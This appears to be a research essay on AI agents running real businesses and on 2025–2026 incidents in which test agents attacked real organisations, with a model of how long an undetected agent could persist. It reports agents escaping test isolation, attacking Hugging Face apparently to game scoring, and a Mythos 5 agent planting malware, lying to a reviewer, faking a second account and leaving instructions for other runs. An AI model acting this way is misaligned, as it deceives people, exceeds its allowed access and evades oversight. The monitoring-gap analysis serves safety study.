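Claude 3.5 Sonnet's breakdown in Vending-Bench, in which it tried to contact the FBI, also grew out of a false belief. It lasted about 18 simulated days, while Claudius recovered in about one real day. Contact with real people may have helped Claudius, although their first correction seemed to make the episode worse. Anthropic does not know what started the episode or how Claudius recovered. Two breakdowns, one simulated and one real, are too few to show whether agents recover more easily in the real world.

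### Better tools and the same helpers

The shop did much better later in the year. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on the second phase, describes newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5) with better tools. Claudius got software to track customers and orders, an inventory list that showed what it had paid for each item, a web browser and a reminder tool. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and Claudius opened shops in New York and London. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts only a little over $14,000 in total sales across seven vending machines, or about $2,000 per machine.

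Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions together, so the improvement has no single identifiable cause. Customer behavior also changed, as staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedures. Claudius now had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them, which made prices higher and waits longer but also more realistic. Because a rule like this is part of the harness, it still applies on day 90, whether or not the agent remembers why it exists.

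Adding a manager helped less. A second agent, titled CEO and running on the same model, cut discounts by about 80% and halved the number of free items. But it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. On some nights the two agents chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence", and one conversation included a claim that it had lasted 12 hours and 47 minutes. A test that skips nights would have missed these conversations, but a test whose clock jumps ahead only when every agent is idle would not have skipped them.

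Claudius relied on people throughout and could not pay for anything without asking a human first. Staff stopped it from signing a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 American law forbids. Another employee persuaded it, with no evidence, that a colleague had won an election for CEO, and the project's overseers had to take the post back. An unsupervised business might not have survived mistakes like these, so the months of operation reflect the work of both the agent and the people who helped it.

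### Leases, permits and staff

Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, then gave agents larger businesses. In a 2026 talk, Petersson said that the vending machines did poorly at first, became workable after about six months, and eventually seemed too easy.

Luna, an agent that runs a store in San Francisco, received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, as KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports. Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Within two weeks of the store's opening, Luna had made staff scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

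An agent called Mona took charge of a café in Stockholm on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026). The preparations involved real waits for outside parties. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* lists a food business registration, the landlord's approvals and a deadline for a $13,000 deposit among the tasks that Mona ranked by priority. Mona also advertised jobs, sorted the applications and hired two baristas.

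The café opened, so Mona and the people around it completed these steps. No simulated business in this field has required as much of an agent. But Andon Labs had supplied the lease, and a real company backed every form. An agent that rented a server under a false identity would face similar delays with nobody to vouch for it.

Mona's orders were often bad. On his weblog, Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff warned that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas started a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see Mona's odder purchases.

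The café's early figures were misleading. It took in over $4,000 in 14 days, but Petersson later said it had lost 6,000 over a few months, without naming the currency. Newspaper coverage had brought unusual demand at the start. A two-week test would have recorded that demand but not the slump that followed, and a test that counted only revenue would have missed the loss.

Andon Labs then replaced the model behind the café, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.5. Gemini had once agreed to a 99% discount, and GPT-5.5 was much harder to persuade. It also seemed to do better financially, but it took over after the opening rush, so the two periods are hard to compare. GPT-5.5 made a subtler mistake when Andon Labs asked it to justify the opening hours. It replied that the current hours were best because there were no sales outside them, but the café had never opened outside them. GPT-5.5 had the whole sales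 history, but that wasn't enough to tell whether other hours would be better.

### Real shops against simulated ones

AI agents appear to run simulated shops considerably better than real ones. The leading models in Vending-Bench finish a simulated year with more than $10,000 in the bank, while Petersson judged that the real store and café were generally doing poorly. Rent doesn't explain the difference, at least for the café, because the chart he showed was negative even without fixed costs.

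The people an agent deals with probably explain much of the gap between simulated and real results. A simulated supplier may cheat, but only in ways the designers thought of. Claudius met customers who flattered it, invented votes and tried to buy gold bars below the market price, partly for fun. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them behave like a friend who wants to be nice. A simulation in which few people ask for favours does little to test that habit. The simulated figures also come from newer models than some of the real figures, so part of the gap may close.

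The comparison is more encouraging on coherence. Anthropic's shop did better in later months than in the first, so long stretches of real time did not seem to wear its agents down, although people kept repairing the set-up. The recorded failures are mostly gullibility, careless ordering and poor inference. These appeared early or kept coming back, and few look like the result of elapsed time. An agent with notes, a stable harness and people who step in can apparently keep a small business going for months. None of these businesses shows how an agent would do without people to correct it, as on a hijacked server.

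### Tests that start from a real history

A real business runs only once, so one can't count how often an agent would repeat a given mistake. At one of Andon Labs' radio stations, which agents also manage, a listener asked for a song strongly associated with Nazi marching, and the agent, a Gemini model, played it. To find out how likely this was, Andon Labs copied the station at that point, with everything the agent had accumulated, and continued it in simulation. It then made the same request 25 times to each of several models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of the trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did, though 0 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

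This method removes one weakness of compressed runs because the copied agent starts with a real past, including old notes, unfinished business and any bad habits, and the tester has to simulate only the next few hours. Petersson also reports that the copied agents showed much less suspicion that they were in a simulation, especially in the first few turns. In one fully simulated run, by contrast, a Claude model considered refusing a refund for a defective item because a simulated customer couldn't be harmed.

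After the copy, however, everyone the agent meets is simulated and any further waits are artificial, as in other tests. The method can show how an agent behaves after three real months, but a fourth month would have to be simulated. It also requires a real deployment to copy, and nobody should create a real covert intrusion for this purpose.

### Five cases and their dates

Shops and cafés have no need for secrecy, but in the cases below, agents were involved in acts that the people affected had not agreed to. Only the oldest case is a deliberate attack by people. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it assessed to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude for espionage. According to the report, human operators chose the targets and stepped in at a few important decisions, while Claude did most of the technical work in between.

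Anthropic's security tests led to four incidents. The company disclosed three, all breaches of real organisations, on 30 July 2026 and the fourth in September. Anthropic says that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but that a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking part in a cyber evaluation. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack, apparently to understand how the evaluation was scored. AISI's incident also happened during a test, and nobody had told the agents to attack the outsiders they chose.

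| Case | Activity | Discovery | Time since the first act |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Under way in mid-September 2025 | Anthropic, in mid-September 2025 | Unclear |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | Separate incidents from April 2026 | Anthropic, which disclosed the first three on 30 July | At most 120 days for those three |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | Known to OpenAI in August | 44 to 74 days |
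| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | At most 5 days for Hugging Face and 9 for OpenAI |
| AISI's test runs | 25–28 July 2026 | AISI's security monitoring on 28 July, after a student had spotted the malicious code | 2 to 3.5 days for AISI |

In the Hugging Face case, the victim and the operator discovered different things. Hugging Face knew that somebody had attacked it and could start to defend itself. Only OpenAI could recognise the attackers as its own agents and contain them, which took several more days. The operator's discovery may be more serious for an agent trying to stay in operation.

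### A late discovery is not a long stay

The last column of the table contains detection lags, and a long lag can follow a very short act. Suppose an activity begins at time *a* and ends at time *e*, and somebody discovers it at time *c*. Then

$$\text{detection lag}=c-a,\qquad \text{undetected activity}=\min(c,e)-a.$$

If an agent did something for ten minutes (an invented figure) on 18 June and the operator found out on 1 August, the detection lag would be 44 days, but the undetected activity would have lasted only ten minutes. During those 44 days, the agent would not have had to remember a goal, renew a login or avoid defenders, and the only trace of its activity would have been an unread log entry.

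Such a long lag is mainly evidence of weak monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* partly accepts this, since it attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security as well as to problems with the model's alignment. AISI's discovery was fast, but according to its *Incident Report* (2026), it came from general security monitoring that flagged unusual data transfers after the fact, and nothing was monitoring the agents as they worked.

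It would therefore be wrong to put 44 or 120 days into the survival formula as if agents had lasted that long. An agent active for the whole period would have left new traces every day, each giving someone another chance to notice it. In the same poorly monitored place, it would probably have lasted less time than the old traces did. These figures could also be too low, because most of these agents were trying to finish a test and had no instructions to remain hidden. An agent that planned for a long stay might last longer.

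Among the cases with clear dates, AISI's has the longest span of activity, up to three and a half days across several separate runs. None of these cases shows an agent staying active and undetected for weeks on its own. GTG-1002 might have come closer, but people were directing it and could supply whatever continuity the agent lacked.

### A reviewer who refused

AISI's incident is a rare example of an agent reaching a real approval step, where a person could say no. The institute gave seven models a security puzzle on two cyber ranges, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. In ten of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, most of them by one agent pursuing a single plan.

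That agent wrongly concluded that an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, would give it a way into the range. It submitted a pull request containing hidden malware. A pull request is a proposed change that takes effect only if the project's maintainer accepts it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) describes what followed. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, warned publicly that the code was malicious. The agent denied it, altered the code and used a second account to vouch for itself. Demir began to doubt himself, but he ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer then closed the request.

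Willison (2026) reproduces the contents of a timeline from AISI's technical report, which runs from 0 to 34.5 hours and marks both the opening of the request and Demir's warning, so the whole exchange took less than a day and a half. Human approval can be fast, so skipping the wait would have saved little time in this case. If a compressed run had used a script to approve the request at once, it would have changed the result by crediting the agent with planting malware in real software.

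A tester might have used a second model to play the maintainer, and it might also have refused, but no tester would have thought to include Demir. He had no role in the project and, according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, was looking for code to improve because more than 20 companies had turned him down for internships. He thought the agent was human because it was lying to him. Anyone can notice an activity in public view, and the longer it stays there, the more people will come across it.

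One refusal doesn't show how often maintainers would refuse. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. When Demir tested the malware, the agent briefly gained access to his isolated environment. A tired maintainer without someone like Demir involved might have accepted the change, and over several weeks an agent could have submitted similar code to many projects.

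Being discovered also did not stop the agent. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) counts three successive versions of the malware, each replacing one that somebody had caught. Demir and the maintainer could block one route, but only AISI could end the run, and it stopped all the runs within an hour of its own alert. In the survival model, *d* should therefore be the daily chance that someone who can stop the agent discovers it. Discoveries by other people make the agent's work harder, so they belong in *w*, the success rate at that work.

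The 34 hours are mixed evidence of coherence. The agent kept to its goal and adapted to each setback, as an agent on a long intrusion would have to. But it misunderstood its situation from the start, because the project had nothing to do with the test. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it considered whether GitHub itself was fake and judged that it probably existed, yet apparently still took the developers for part of the exercise. Persistence on its own can make a false belief more harmful, and nobody in the agent's own set-up was there to correct this one.

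The agent left public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same puzzle, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and agents in later runs found and used them. Testers normally start each run from a clean environment, but they can't reset the internet. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's analysis, 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs affected real people or organisations. This figure is hard to interpret because earlier runs may have made later ones more likely to go wrong, in which case the nine are not independent. Anthropic has since replayed the situation with newer models, which began the same attack far less often.

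### The cases that nobody found

The table includes only cases that someone noticed. An agent that stayed active and hidden for months would be missing from it, so the short spans don't show that agents can't last longer. Mandiant's dwell times have the same limitation, though they rest on many more cases.

AI companies can reduce this problem in their own tests, because they keep transcripts. After the incidents, Anthropic scanned a large set of them for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity. The result is reassuring, but the scan's accuracy has been measured only on those four incidents. Although it found them all, at the 95% confidence level it could still miss up to 60% of such incidents. All four also came from tests built by the same partner, and an incident of another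 kind might be harder to spot. AISI is also auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

METR instead assessed what agents could have done, whether or not anyone had caught them doing it. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments in early 2026 but not make them highly robust. It tentatively planned to repeat the assessment late in the year.

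When agents run outside these companies' services, there may be no transcripts to search. Anthropic could discover GTG-1002 because the attackers used its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider would have seen the requests, and the first sign of the campaign would have had to come from a victim.
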